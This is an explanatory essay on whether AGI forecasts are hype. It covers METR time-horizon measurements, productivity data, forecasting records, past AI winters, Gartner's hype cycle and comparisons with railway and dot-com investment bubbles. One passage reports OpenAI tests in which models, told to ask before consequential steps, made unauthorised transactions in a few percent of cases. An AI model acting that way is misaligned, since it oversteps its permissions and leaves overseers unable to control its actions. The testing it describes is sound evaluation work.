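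The last row is a lower bound, because METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Once a model can do nearly all of these tasks, its estimated horizon depends on how the curve is assumed to continue beyond the tasks METR has timed, and small changes in the assumptions change the estimate a lot. Any horizon of several days quoted for a 2026 model on these tasks is an extrapolation.

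A 50% chance of success is also a low standard for work. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, with an older set of tasks, it put the 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and the 80% horizon at only 27 minutes. METR fits a curve in which the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time the task length doubles. The two horizons are 3.4 doublings apart and differ by ln 4, or 1.39, in log-odds, so each doubling lowers the log-odds by about 0.4, which is enough to work out the rest of the curve.

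| Length of task for a skilled person | Opus 4.5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 90% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |

The model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden cutoff. It does surprisingly well on programming tasks that take a full day, completing nearly half, but fails surprisingly often on tasks that take ten minutes. Enthusiasts can point to its success on the long tasks, while skeptics can point out that whoever signs off the work must check it every time.

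The stricter 80% horizon is rising too. By May 2026 a model had reached 3 hours 6 minutes, about seven times Opus 4.5's 27 minutes, although METR had changed its tasks in between. Karpathy may be right that each extra nine of reliability takes the same effort, but the labs seem to be putting in that effort faster than he expected. METR's tasks are still limited to software and similar technical work, and they come with clear instructions and a way to check the result, both of which much office work lacks.

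### Growth and productivity

Satya Nadella's test for the transformation was world economic growth of 10% a year. By that test it has not happened, since in October 2025 the International Monetary Fund expected the world economy to grow by 3.2% that year and 3.1% in 2026, close to its usual pace.

Productivity, or output per hour worked, should respond to AI sooner than total growth does. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that productivity in American business grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, which some commentators took as a sign of AI's effect. Productivity was 1.9% higher than in the same quarter a year earlier, a gain slightly below the average since the 1940s. Quarterly figures fluctuate, so a single quarter is weak evidence for any theory.

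AI use would have to be extensive to show up in economic growth statistics. Suppose that 22% of firms use AI for a tenth of their work, and that it cuts the cost of that work by a quarter. The economy then saves 0.22 × 0.10 × 0.25, or about 0.55%, of its costs. Spread over four years, this adds about 0.14 percentage points to yearly growth, which is too little to distinguish from normal variation. Adding 8 points in a single year would require, for example, 80% of firms to start using AI for 40% of their work within that year, with the same saving.

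The 22% figure comes from what American firms told the Census Bureau. The share that said they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). The other two numbers are guesses, and large firms adopt AI more than small ones, so the true saving could easily be two or three times as big and still be hard to see. All the growth figures here also date from before Astra.

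### What firms report

The effects of AI should appear in company data earlier than in national statistics. In August 2026 the consulting firm McKinsey published *The state of AI in 2026*, based on a survey of companies. Among firms with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of all respondents reported any effect of AI on operating profit, compared with 39% in the 2025 survey.

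Profit can understate the benefits of AI, because competition can pass them on to customers. If every accounting firm halves the cost of its audits and cuts its prices to match, clients gain and no firm's profit rises. Firms that began scaling up agents last spring may also still be paying for the change. Even so, most managers could not point to any gain, in a year when the models improved greatly and the managers had good reason to justify their spending. McKinsey earns money by advising firms on AI, so it had little reason to want this result.

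Surveys like this also rely on managers judging the effect correctly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) showed how badly people can misjudge it. In the study, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI allowed on a random selection of the tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the programmers had expected it to make them faster and still believed afterwards that it had. The study used tools from early 2025, when the time horizon was about an hour, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools, but the finding that people can misjudge AI's effect on their work is more lasting.

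Software is the most favorable test for AI, because programmers adopted it early and machines can check much of their work. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang compared programmers' coding activity with their finished output. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

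Those numbers are consistent if writing code is only part of making software. Suppose coding takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and getting approval take the other 64%. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, a release takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or 77%, of the time it used to, so the team ships 30% more releases.

A 30% rise in software releases would be a very large gain in most industries, but the flat downloads are more worrying for AI's promoters. The extra programs may serve small groups, users may not have found them yet, or people may already have had most of the software they wanted.

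### Which forecasts came true

Neither side has a good record, and they have tended to be wrong about different things.

| Forecast | Made in | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk: AI smarter than the smartest human, probably the next year and within two | April 2024 | Nothing by April 2026 that most researchers would accept |
| Sam Altman: in 2025 AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce | January 2025 | Agents spread, but productivity grew at about its usual rate |
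| Dario Amodei: AI writes 90% of code in three to six months, and essentially all of it in twelve | March 2025 | At Anthropic itself, over 80% in May 2026 |
| Yann LeCun: no language model will learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | January 2022 | Chatbots answered such questions correctly by early 2023 |
| Superforecasters: AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 (median) | 2022 | July 2025 |
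| Gary Marcus: no AGI in 2025 | January 2025 | Correct |

Amodei's forecast was about code in general, and 14 months later even his own company fell short of it by its own count. But AI's share of the company's code had been in the low single digits at the start of 2025, so anyone who had dismissed the forecast as marketing and assumed that little would change would have been much further off than he was.

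Cautious predictions about AI have been more wrong in mathematics than in any other field. In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems on which the best models scored below 2%. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, expected such problems to remain beyond AI for at least several years. Epoch added a still harder tier in July 2025, and 14 months later OpenAI's Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of it. OpenAI paid for the original benchmark and had access to most of its problems, though it agreed not to train on them. This is some reason for suspicion, but rival companies' models have improved almost as much, with Claude Fable 5.1 scoring 87.8%.

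Neither the hype before GPT-5's release in August 2025 nor the disappointment after it was a reliable guide to how fast the models were improving. Altman had promised something like a team of experts with doctorates in your pocket. Users found silly mistakes, missed the friendlier model it replaced, and complained so much that OpenAI brought the old one back within days. Marcus called GPT-5 overdue, overhyped and underwhelming, and many people decided that progress had stalled. But METR's time horizon had grown about sixtyfold, from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to over three hours for GPT-5. OpenAI had released several stronger models between the two, and the public compared GPT-5 with the latest of those, which was less than four months old.

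The promoters have been roughly right about test scores, but their predictions were too early for everything that depends on other people changing how they work. Many sceptics said language models could never do certain things that the models then did within a year or two, but the sceptics' doubts about dates and profits have held up well.

### Why tests race ahead of the economy

Fast gains on tests and slow effects on the economy can both be real. One possible reason, consistent with the software figures, is that a test isolates the part of a job that a machine can do, while economic output depends on the whole job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. AI did become very good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still hire radiologists, who also talk to other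 doctors, decide which scans to take, deal with unusual cases and take responsibility for mistakes.

The need for human supervision also limits how much AI can speed up work. OpenAI tested whether its models would do things users had not wanted, using deliberately tricky workplace tasks with vague instructions and muddled permissions. Astra had instructions to ask before any consequential step, but it still made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the tests for that fault, compared with 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Ordinary office work has fewer such traps, but a finance director who reads those numbers will still have a person supervise the model, and the work can then go no faster than that person.

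If Marcus is right that models do best on tasks where a machine can verify the answer, many benchmarks overstate their general ability, because they consist of such tasks. As long as that holds, test scores may well run ahead of other measures of progress.

Promoters attribute the gap between AI's test results and its economic effects to a lag. They say the ability already exists and the effects will come once slow-moving firms reorganise their work around AI. Sceptics say that the tests measure the wrong thing, and that AI able to replace workers would already be replacing them. Both explanations fit the data so far, including total figures for growth and productivity.

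If AI does a share *s* of a software team's work almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the team's output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*).

| Share of the work that AI does | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| 36% | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Most of the gain comes when the last human steps are automated. An economy two years away from AGI could therefore look similar to one that will never have it, which lets promoters keep saying that the big effects are close.

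The lag is only a partial excuse, because the effects in the middle rows of the table should appear first. If Astra and its successors are taking over reviewing and testing as well as coding, software releases should rise by much more than 30% over the next year or two, starting with the firms that adopted agents earliest. If those firms are still releasing only 30% more software in 2028, with far better models, the lag will be a poor explanation.

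## Earlier booms and busts in AI, and the hype-cycle model

Several times since the 1950s, AI researchers have demonstrated something remarkable on a small scale and predicted much more within a few years. Governments or companies funded the larger version, which came late or never, and then stopped funding the work. An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it collapse after unmet promises. Histories of the field usually count two, beginning in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s.

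### Perceptrons, chess and translation

On 7 July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research showed reporters the perceptron, an early neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. The Navy had supported the work for a year, according to KubeDojo's *The Perceptron*. An IBM 704, a room-sized computer, learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. According to *The machine that learned too early* (2026), the next day's New York Times described a machine that would "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The Navy expected to have, in about a year and for about $100,000, a first version that could read and write.

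The newspaper's larger claims came from Rosenblatt himself. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes him on brains that could reproduce themselves on an assembly line. The machine he built, the Mark I Perceptron, told squares from circles 99.8% of the time and learned to tell the letter X from the letter E after 20 examples. That was an achievement for its time, but far from a machine that could walk and talk.

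In its simplest form, a perceptron gives each light sensor a weight, adds up the weights of the sensors that are lit, and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. When the output is wrong, it adjusts the weights. It can't learn some simple rules, such as outputting yes only when exactly one of two lamps is on. Each lamp's weight would have to exceed the threshold, and the threshold can't be below zero, because the perceptron must output no when both lamps are off. The sum of the two weights would then also exceed the threshold, so the perceptron would wrongly output yes when both lamps are on.

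Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT analysed limits of this kind in a 1969 book, and support for neural networks, already weak, nearly disappeared. Researchers later overcame these limits by training several layers of weights at once. Today's LLMs are neural networks with many layers, so the line of research behind the most ridiculed promise of 1958 eventually produced machines that talk and write.

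Herbert Simon and Allen Newell took a different approach, writing programs that searched for solutions by following rules. Their Logic Theorist had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work on logic. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), an address Simon gave in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, made four forecasts for the next ten years. According to Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Simon and Newell also expected computers to handle, in a "visible future", the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds. This was a forecast of AGI, made forty years before Gubrud used the term.

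| Simon and Newell's forecast for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996 |
| A computer writes music that critics find aesthetically valuable | Programs were imitating Bach well by the 1990s, but critics disagreed about the value |
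| Most theories in psychology take the form of computer programs | Some do, but most still don't |

Simon and Newell were right that computers could do the first two things, but both took about thirty years longer than they had predicted. One expert, quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, recalled reading about the program behind the chess forecast and laughing, "because I knew too much about chess". In 1968 the best chess programs still played well below master level, according to AGIRecord, a website that tracks AI forecasts. Simon was still confident in 1965, when he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

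Simon's evidence was one program that did well on one kind of problem, in which a computer can check every step. He had research to fund, but he seems to have believed his forecasts. He also staked his reputation on dates that anyone could check, which most people who forecast AGI today have not done.

Machine translation was the most expensive of these early hopes. In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University had a computer translate about sixty Russian sentences into English, using 250 words and six rules of grammar. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, thought machine translation in several important fields might be achieved within three to five years. The Cold War gave the US government reason to want Russian papers in English. According to Hutchins (1996), the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA spent about $20 million on the research over about a decade.

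In April 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up a committee, ALPAC, to judge what funding for machine translation had achieved. In *Language and Machines* (1966), the committee reported that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text without human help, and that none was "in immediate prospect". It also found that human translation was cheaper for documents with more than 20 readers, according to an account of the report by the translation company Pangeanic. A rough translation takes each reader longer to understand, so the extra cost grows with the number of readers.

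Some research continued after the report, including at Wayne State University, according to Pangeanic. But Nelson (1967), writing in Science, counted only a small number of American institutions that still had projects and judged that "the bloom is now off the rose". ALPAC was right about the immediate prospects for machine translation. Computers took three or four more decades to translate general text well enough for everyday use, and they did so mainly by learning from huge collections of translated text that researchers did not have in 1966.

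### Lighthill's report

James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids, wrote the best-known verdict on British AI research. In *Artificial Intelligence*, he promised only a lay person's view after two months of reading and talking to researchers. John McCarthy wrote in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Brian Flowers, the head of the Science Research Council, had asked for the survey to help the council decide which AI projects to fund. The council was the main source of money for university science in Britain, so Lighthill's opinion mattered a great deal.

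Some researchers wrote to Lighthill that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with as much knowledge as a person, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He compared these predictions with the work he found and was doubtful. The leading British group, at Edinburgh, had a robot called Freddy that could pick wooden parts out of a heap and assemble a toy car. Lighthill approved of practical automation and of using computers to study the brain, but he thought little of the work that fell between the two, which included general-purpose robots.

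His main technical argument concerned the "combinatorial explosion". A program that has ten options at each step and checks a million sequences a second can search all 100,000 five-step sequences in a tenth of a second. Searching every ten-step sequence takes nearly three hours, and every fifteen-step sequence about 32 years. A program that solves a toy problem instantly may therefore be useless on a real problem only three times as long.

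McCarthy, who had named the field in the 1950s, objected that Lighthill's categories left out the main subject of AI research, which was how problem solving works in general, apart from any application or brain. The objection was reasonable, but it did not help the council decide whether the research would produce anything useful. Lighthill's argument about search was also stronger than the conclusion he drew from it. Researchers knew about the combinatorial explosion and could postpone it with better ways of choosing which sequences to try. Even so, Deep Blue had to search about 200 million positions a second in 1997, on hardware that nobody in 1973 could have built.

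The council published the survey in 1973 alongside replies, including one from Donald Michie, who had built up the Edinburgh group (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973, *Lighthill Report*). The replies changed little, and over the next few years public support for AI in Britain shrank to a handful of universities. Disappointing results were part of the reason, as were quarrels among the Edinburgh researchers. Money for open-ended AI research was also falling in the United States, partly because the Mansfield Amendment of 1969 required the Defense Department to fund only research with a direct military purpose.

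### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

Researchers revived AI in the 1980s by promising less. An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as rules, such as "if the order includes this disk drive, add that cable", and a program applies the rules to each new case. One of the first commercial successes was XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation began using in 1980 to work out which parts each customer's order needed. The company estimated that XCON saved it tens of millions of dollars a year. Other firms built their own systems, and by the late 1980s the AI industry had billions of dollars in sales.

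The expert-systems boom ended badly even though it had paying customers and a working product. Expert systems lacked the common sense to handle cases outside their rules, and people had to write and maintain every rule by hand. By 1987 XCON had more than 6,000 rules, and Digital's engineers were changing about half of them each year as the products changed.

Many buyers ran their expert systems on Lisp machines, expensive computers built for Lisp, the language that most American AI researchers used. Symbolics, the best-known maker, initially sold them for around $100,000 each. The market, worth about half a billion dollars a year, collapsed in 1987 because ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun could now run the same programs for much less. Symbolics went bankrupt in 1993. The collapse is weak evidence about whether the software worked, since a customer who replaced a Lisp machine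 with a Sun could keep using the same expert system.

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan that promised computers able to reason with large stores of knowledge, understand speech and pictures, and translate languages. Other countries feared falling behind. The United States responded with its Strategic Computing Initiative, and Britain, a decade after the Lighthill report, put £350 million of public and industrial money into the Alvey programme, which included AI.

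By 1992 the Japanese government had spent more than $400 million. Its researchers had built parallel computers that ran logic programs quickly, but they had not come close to building a machine that could hold a conversation. Japanese manufacturers did not want the technology, and the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

Some of the clearest warnings came from inside the field. At the American AI society's 1984 meeting, Minsky and Roger Schank, another leading researcher, told colleagues that expectations had run out of control and that a winter would follow. It came within about three years. Both men had careers in AI to protect, so they had reason to predict the opposite.

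### Gartner's hype cycle

Each of these booms rose and fell in a similar way, and many people in technology think they know what follows the fall. Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, began drawing the pattern in 1995, after noticing that interest in a new technology tended to rise, fall and then return, according to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'*. Gartner's *2026年代理型AI技术成熟度曲线* (2026), a chart for AI agents, comes with definitions of the cycle's five stages:

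- The *innovation trigger* is an event, such as a breakthrough or a product launch, that gets people talking.
- At the *peak of inflated expectations*, use is growing but there is more hype than proof.
- In the *trough of disillusionment*, early users report poor performance and low returns.
- On the *slope of enlightenment*, some users benefit and others learn how to adapt the technology.
- On the *plateau of productivity*, the technology becomes mainstream.

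Gartner's curve has time on one axis and expectations on the other, and big companies use the charts to decide when to invest. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) offered them as a "scorecard to separate hype from reality". But Gartner's analysts have been vague about the timing. The current definitions say that a technology often takes three to five years to complete the cycle and that some fall off along the way, while a Gartner analyst told The Irish Times that cycles can last 10 to 30 years. Hardly any technology could refute a curve with such loose timing, because a product that people still complain about after eight years may be in the trough or may have fallen off.

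*The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (Shi and Herniman, 2023) offers a plausible explanation for the hype cycle's shape. It distinguishes emotional expectations, which spread and fade quickly, from logical ones, which build up slowly as people see results. Adding the two can produce a peak, a trough and a recovery, as the invented figures below illustrate.

| Year | Excitement | Confidence from results, if the technology works | Total if it works | Total if it doesn't |
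|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 80 | 5 | 85 | 80 |
| 3 | 30 | 15 | 45 | 30 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 70 | 70 | 0 |

The two totals look much alike for the first three years. A collapse in excitement in year 3 shows that people had been too excited, which was true in both cases. It doesn't show whether the technology works, so the trough is not evidence that a recovery is coming.

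Researchers who checked the curve against data have mostly been unimpressed. Steinert and Leifer (*Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, 2010) studied 46 technologies in Gartner's energy and utilities reports from 2003 to 2009. For tidal power, solar panels and a cleaner way of generating electricity from coal, they compared Gartner's placements with counts of news articles and online searches. They strongly criticised the method and recommended that Gartner base it on a mathematical model. Seven years is a short period for technologies that develop as slowly as power stations, so the study is better evidence about how Gartner places technologies on the curve than about whether they eventually recover.

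Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found the reports inconsistent with one another. They suggested keeping the idea of hype but not necessarily the cycle, by looking for peaks and disappointments within ordinary models of how products spread. The same year, the investor Michael Mullany reviewed twenty years of hype-cycle charts in an article introduced by Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). The first chart, from 1995, included object-oriented programming, which is now widely used, and "emergent computing", which almost nobody remembers. Speech recognition seemed nearly ready on that chart but took decades longer. The smartphone first appeared on the charts in 2006, already on the slope of enlightenment, without having had a peak.

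The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, first published in August 2024, extended Mullany's work and estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not recover. If the fifth that complete the cycle are the four in ten that recover, then about half of all technologies fall into the trough, since 40% of 50% is 20%. Cloud computing never had a bust, while home 3D printers had one and have not recovered. All these estimates depend on where Gartner's analysts placed each technology.

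Shi and Herniman describe a result from the Netherlands that is more favourable to the hype-cycle model. Alkemade and Suurs studied several thousand public statements about alternative vehicle fuels from 2000 to 2008 and found signs of a hype cycle for all three fuels they examined. But Shi and Herniman conclude that academic work has done little beyond confirming that hype occurs. They also note that the model's vertical axis is unclear, because researchers use a technology's visibility to measure expectations of it. A month of news stories about chatbots giving dangerous medical advice, for example, would raise visibility but lower expectations.

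In August 2025 Gartner placed generative AI in the "trough of disillusionment", BigDATAwire (2025) reported. Only 43% of organisations said their data was ready for AI. Gartner's chart tracks buyers' expectations, and the problems Gartner cited then were messy data and missing skills at the firms that bought AI, while the models kept improving.

A technology's position on the curve also depends on what counts as one technology. Gartner now has a separate chart for AI agents, although most agents run on the same language models as the chatbots in the trough. Gartner (2026) reports that 17% of organisations have deployed agents and more than 60% expect to within two years, but predicts that companies will cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027. Both sceptics and promoters could cite that outcome, because many projects would be cancelled but most would survive.

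### How the present boom compares

In the 1950s, as now, the boldest forecasts came from people who were building the technology and needed funding. They also generalised from narrow demonstrations. The Georgetown translators chose sentences that their six rules could handle, and the Navy predicted a self-aware machine after a demonstration of telling apart two kinds of marked card. A lab that presents a score on small games as the start of an AGI era makes a similar leap, although from much stronger evidence. Fear of a foreign rival also recurs, with China now in the place of the Soviet Union and Japan.

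AI demonstrations have changed more than the forecasts. At the 1954 Georgetown-IBM demonstration of machine translation, nobody outside the project could type in their own sentences. Today hundreds of millions of people can try the models on whatever they like, and outside groups such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute set tests that the labs did not choose. This makes it much harder to hide that a system works only on prepared examples, but users still discover reliability problems only over months of work.

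Customers now pay for a much larger share of the work. ALPAC could end most of the support for machine translation because the money came from three government agencies and the committee advised all of them. No committee could do that to a company like Anthropic, which took in roughly $35 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Private funding is not necessarily more stable, though, since the private customers who bought Lisp machines left within about a year.

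Expert systems became harder to maintain as they grew, because people wrote the rules. Language models have become more capable as companies have added data and computing power, which has given investors a reason to keep spending that buyers of expert systems lacked. If the improvements stopped, that reason would disappear, and far more money would be at risk than in earlier busts. The Abilene data centre alone cost about thirty times what Japan's government spent on the whole Fifth Generation project, after adjusting for inflation.

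### Two bad arguments from history

Some sceptics reason that AI has always disappointed, so this boom will end like the others. The rule of succession, from probability theory, seems to support them. Under this rule, if something has failed *n* times out of *n*, the chance of another failure is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Counting the early forecasts, Lighthill's period and the expert systems as three failures gives 4/5, or 80%. But the rule assumes that all the cases are alike and that nobody knows anything else about the next one. The earlier booms failed for particular reasons, such as hand-written rules that nobody could keep up to date, so sceptics of the current boom have to show that something comparable is wrong now.

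The old failures are also almost no help in judging when AGI will arrive. Whether it arrives in 2035 or 2135, Simon's forecast of machines that could do any work by 1985 would have failed, and so would the forecasts in Lighthill's letters. The failures are much better evidence about forecasters. Able people who knew the technology well have been confident and wrong by decades, so the confidence of the experts building AI should not persuade anyone by itself.

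Promoters argue that sceptics said computers would never play chess, translate or write, and computers did all three. This argument overlooks the sceptics who were right. Anyone who said in 1982 that Japan would not have thinking computers in ten years was right, but people rarely quote them because nothing happened later to recall their doubts. The chess expert who laughed at Simon was right for about forty years, and Minsky and Schank were right when most of the industry was wrong. As with the recent forecasts about language models, sceptics did rather well when they doubted that something would happen by a given date, but badly when they said it would never happen.

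In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked Simon's forecasts and compared early progress in AI to climbing a tree to reach the moon. He pointed out that no program could yet play even amateur chess, two years before Simon's deadline for a computer to become world champion. An MIT program beat Dreyfus at chess in 1967, but it took another thirty years for a computer to beat the world champion.

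## The AI investment boom compared with earlier technology bubbles

The market for Lisp machines that collapsed in 1987 was worth about half a billion dollars a year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026 at more than $210 billion, or half a billion dollars about every five hours. Many people who call AGI hype also call this spending a bubble, and they often treat the two claims as one.

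A bubble is a rise in asset prices or investment that later earnings do not justify, followed by a fall. Because those earnings are not yet known, nobody can be sure of a bubble while it lasts. Fakti.bg's *The AI bubble has partially burst, but the major risk remains* (2026) reports the view of Vincent Mortier, chief investment officer of the fund manager Amundi, that people usually find out about a bubble when it bursts. Even a fall does not prove that there was a bubble. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value between the end of 1999 and the autumn of 2001, but anyone who bought at the top and held them for twenty years made a large profit.

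Whether AI investments are overpriced is a different question from whether AGI is near. If a lab built AGI in 2028, four rivals followed within months, and one of them gave its model away, the price of AI would fall close to the cost of running it. Customers would benefit greatly, but the shareholders who had paid for the data centres could lose most of their money. If AGI never arrived but most offices worldwide ended up paying $100 a month per worker for software that drafts letters and checks invoices, AI shares might turn out to have been underpriced.

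### Railways and fibre

Britain's railway mania began with a real success, the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and paid its shareholders close to 10% a year. Railway shares roughly doubled between the start of 1843 and August 1845, according to William Quinn and John Turner's *Boom and Bust* (2020). In 1846 Parliament passed more than 250 acts for new lines. Investors could buy shares for a small deposit and owed the rest when the company called for it, so construction spending continued long after the enthusiasm had gone. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found in *Collective Hallucinations and Inefficient Markets* (2010) that spending peaked in 1847 at close to 7% of British output.

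By 1850 the railway shares had lost about two thirds of their peak value. Charlotte Brontë told her publisher in 1849 that her shares in one railway, which had once reached £120, were down to £20. Odlyzko argues that investors could have known from figures available at the time that there would not be enough traffic to produce the profits they expected.

Britain's railway lines remained after railway share prices fell. The country had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843 and more than 6,000 by the end of 1850, and passenger numbers roughly tripled over that period. Claims in 1845 that railways would remake the country and that railway shares were far too expensive would both have been right.

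The internet boom of 1995 to 2002 followed much the same pattern. The Nasdaq, the American stock index that includes most technology companies, rose about fivefold between the middle of 1995 and March 2000, then lost 78% by October 2002. Meanwhile, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates in *Honey, AI Capex Is Eating the Economy* (2025) that their spending peaked at about 1% of American output.

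The justification for the cables was a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. In 1998 Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman, then at AT&T, worked out that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold at the claimed rate and eightfold at the rate they found. According to a widely quoted 2001 estimate, less than 3% of the installed fibre was in use. In July 2002 Michael Powell, who chaired the US telecoms regulator, told senators that the industry had lost about 500,000 jobs and $2 trillion in market value.

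Video streaming and cloud computing later used the fibre laid during the dot-com boom, which was cheap by then. But the Nasdaq did not regain its 2000 peak until 2015. Cisco, which made much of the equipment that directs internet traffic, lost about $1 billion in its 2001 financial year but soon returned to profit, and its yearly sales have tripled since 2000. Its shares did not return to their March 2000 price until December 2025.

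### Why technologies produce bubbles

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez argues that speculative booms and crashes are a normal part of how new technologies spread. She describes five technological revolutions since the 1770s, including railways, mass production and computing. Each begins with an installation phase, in which financiers invest increasingly on speculation and fund more infrastructure than anyone yet needs. A crash follows, then a deployment phase, in which established firms run the infrastructure, governments regulate it, and the benefits reach the rest of the economy over two or three decades.

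If AI follows this pattern, a crash is likely and the most useful years will come after it. But AI fits the pattern awkwardly. Perez dates the computing revolution from Intel's microprocessor of 1971 and treats the dot-com crash as part of its turning point, and in a 2024 essay she placed AI inside that revolution. Under her scheme, another frenzy 25 years after the crash would be unexpected unless the deployment phase has been very slow to start. The theory rests on only five cases with rather flexible dates, which makes it about as hard to refute as Gartner's hype cycle.

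Whether a bubble brings lasting benefits depends partly on how long the infrastructure it funded stays useful after the crash. Railway embankments have lasted more than 170 years, and fibre lasts for decades. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for about six years. The other 35% went on data centres, with useful lives of 7 to 40 years. If demand for AI arrived ten years late, the buildings and power lines would still be useful, but most of the money would have gone on equipment that was no longer usable.

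In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch of the University of Maryland compared 58 technologies to find out why some new technologies produce bubbles and others do not. They concluded that a bubble is more likely when nobody knows how the technology will make money, when investors can buy shares in companies tied to it alone, when many of those investors are novices, and when there is a compelling story about the future. Radio in the 1920s is a good example. It clearly worked, but no one was sure who would pay for it, and shares of the Radio Corporation of America rose sharply before losing more than 95% of their value by 1932.

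AI meets most of these conditions. It is unclear whether the profits will go to the labs, the chipmakers, the cloud companies or the customers. Anthropic's listing in November let ordinary investors buy shares in a very large company that does little except build AI. As for novices, OpenAI is working with banks to raise money from wealthy individuals and the general public, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). NDTV Profit's *The AI Trade is Done* (2026), an opinion column, recalls that in the months after ChatGPT appeared, BuzzFeed's shares tripled overnight because the company said it would use AI to produce content. The columnist says the Nasdaq is about 18% below its 2026 high and the average share in a company that depends on AI alone is down 53%.

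AGI is the story that supports high valuations for AI companies. It describes a product that every employer would want, with no obvious limit on its revenue, and it lets people who cannot judge a model's quality agree that the company behind it is worth a great deal. In October 2025 Goldfarb told Brian Merchant, for Wired's *AI Is the Bubble to Burst Them All*, that AI scored eight out of eight on the framework. That score is a judgement about investors and is little evidence of what the technology can do. Aviation also had a bubble, after Charles Lindbergh flew the Atlantic alone in 1927, and aeroplanes later did most of what enthusiasts had hoped.

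The prospect of AGI matters less to the companies that pay for most of the building. Fitzgerald counts how often executives mention superintelligence on their quarterly calls with investors, and his latest count for both Amazon and Alphabet was zero. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, talked instead of a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and of a cloud business with a trillion dollars in yearly revenue within five to ten years. His forecast may prove just as wrong as a forecast of AGI, but it concerns demand for computing, which could hold up even if AGI is a century away. The case that belief in AGI inflated the boom is therefore stronger for the labs and their backers than for Amazon.

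### The boom of 2026 in figures

By the end of October, the four large companies expected to spend $720–740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Fitzgerald. That is about 2.3% of annual American output, which is roughly $32 trillion.

| | British railways | US telecoms and dot-coms | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in the peak year, as a share of national output | Close to 7% (1847) | About 1% (telecoms, 2000) | About 2.3% (four companies, 2026) |
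| Fall in share prices | About two thirds, 1845–50 | 78% for the Nasdaq, 2000–02 | About 18% for the Nasdaq by late 2026 |
| Left behind | About 4,000 miles of new line | Fibre, mostly unused at first | Data centres, power plants and ageing chips |

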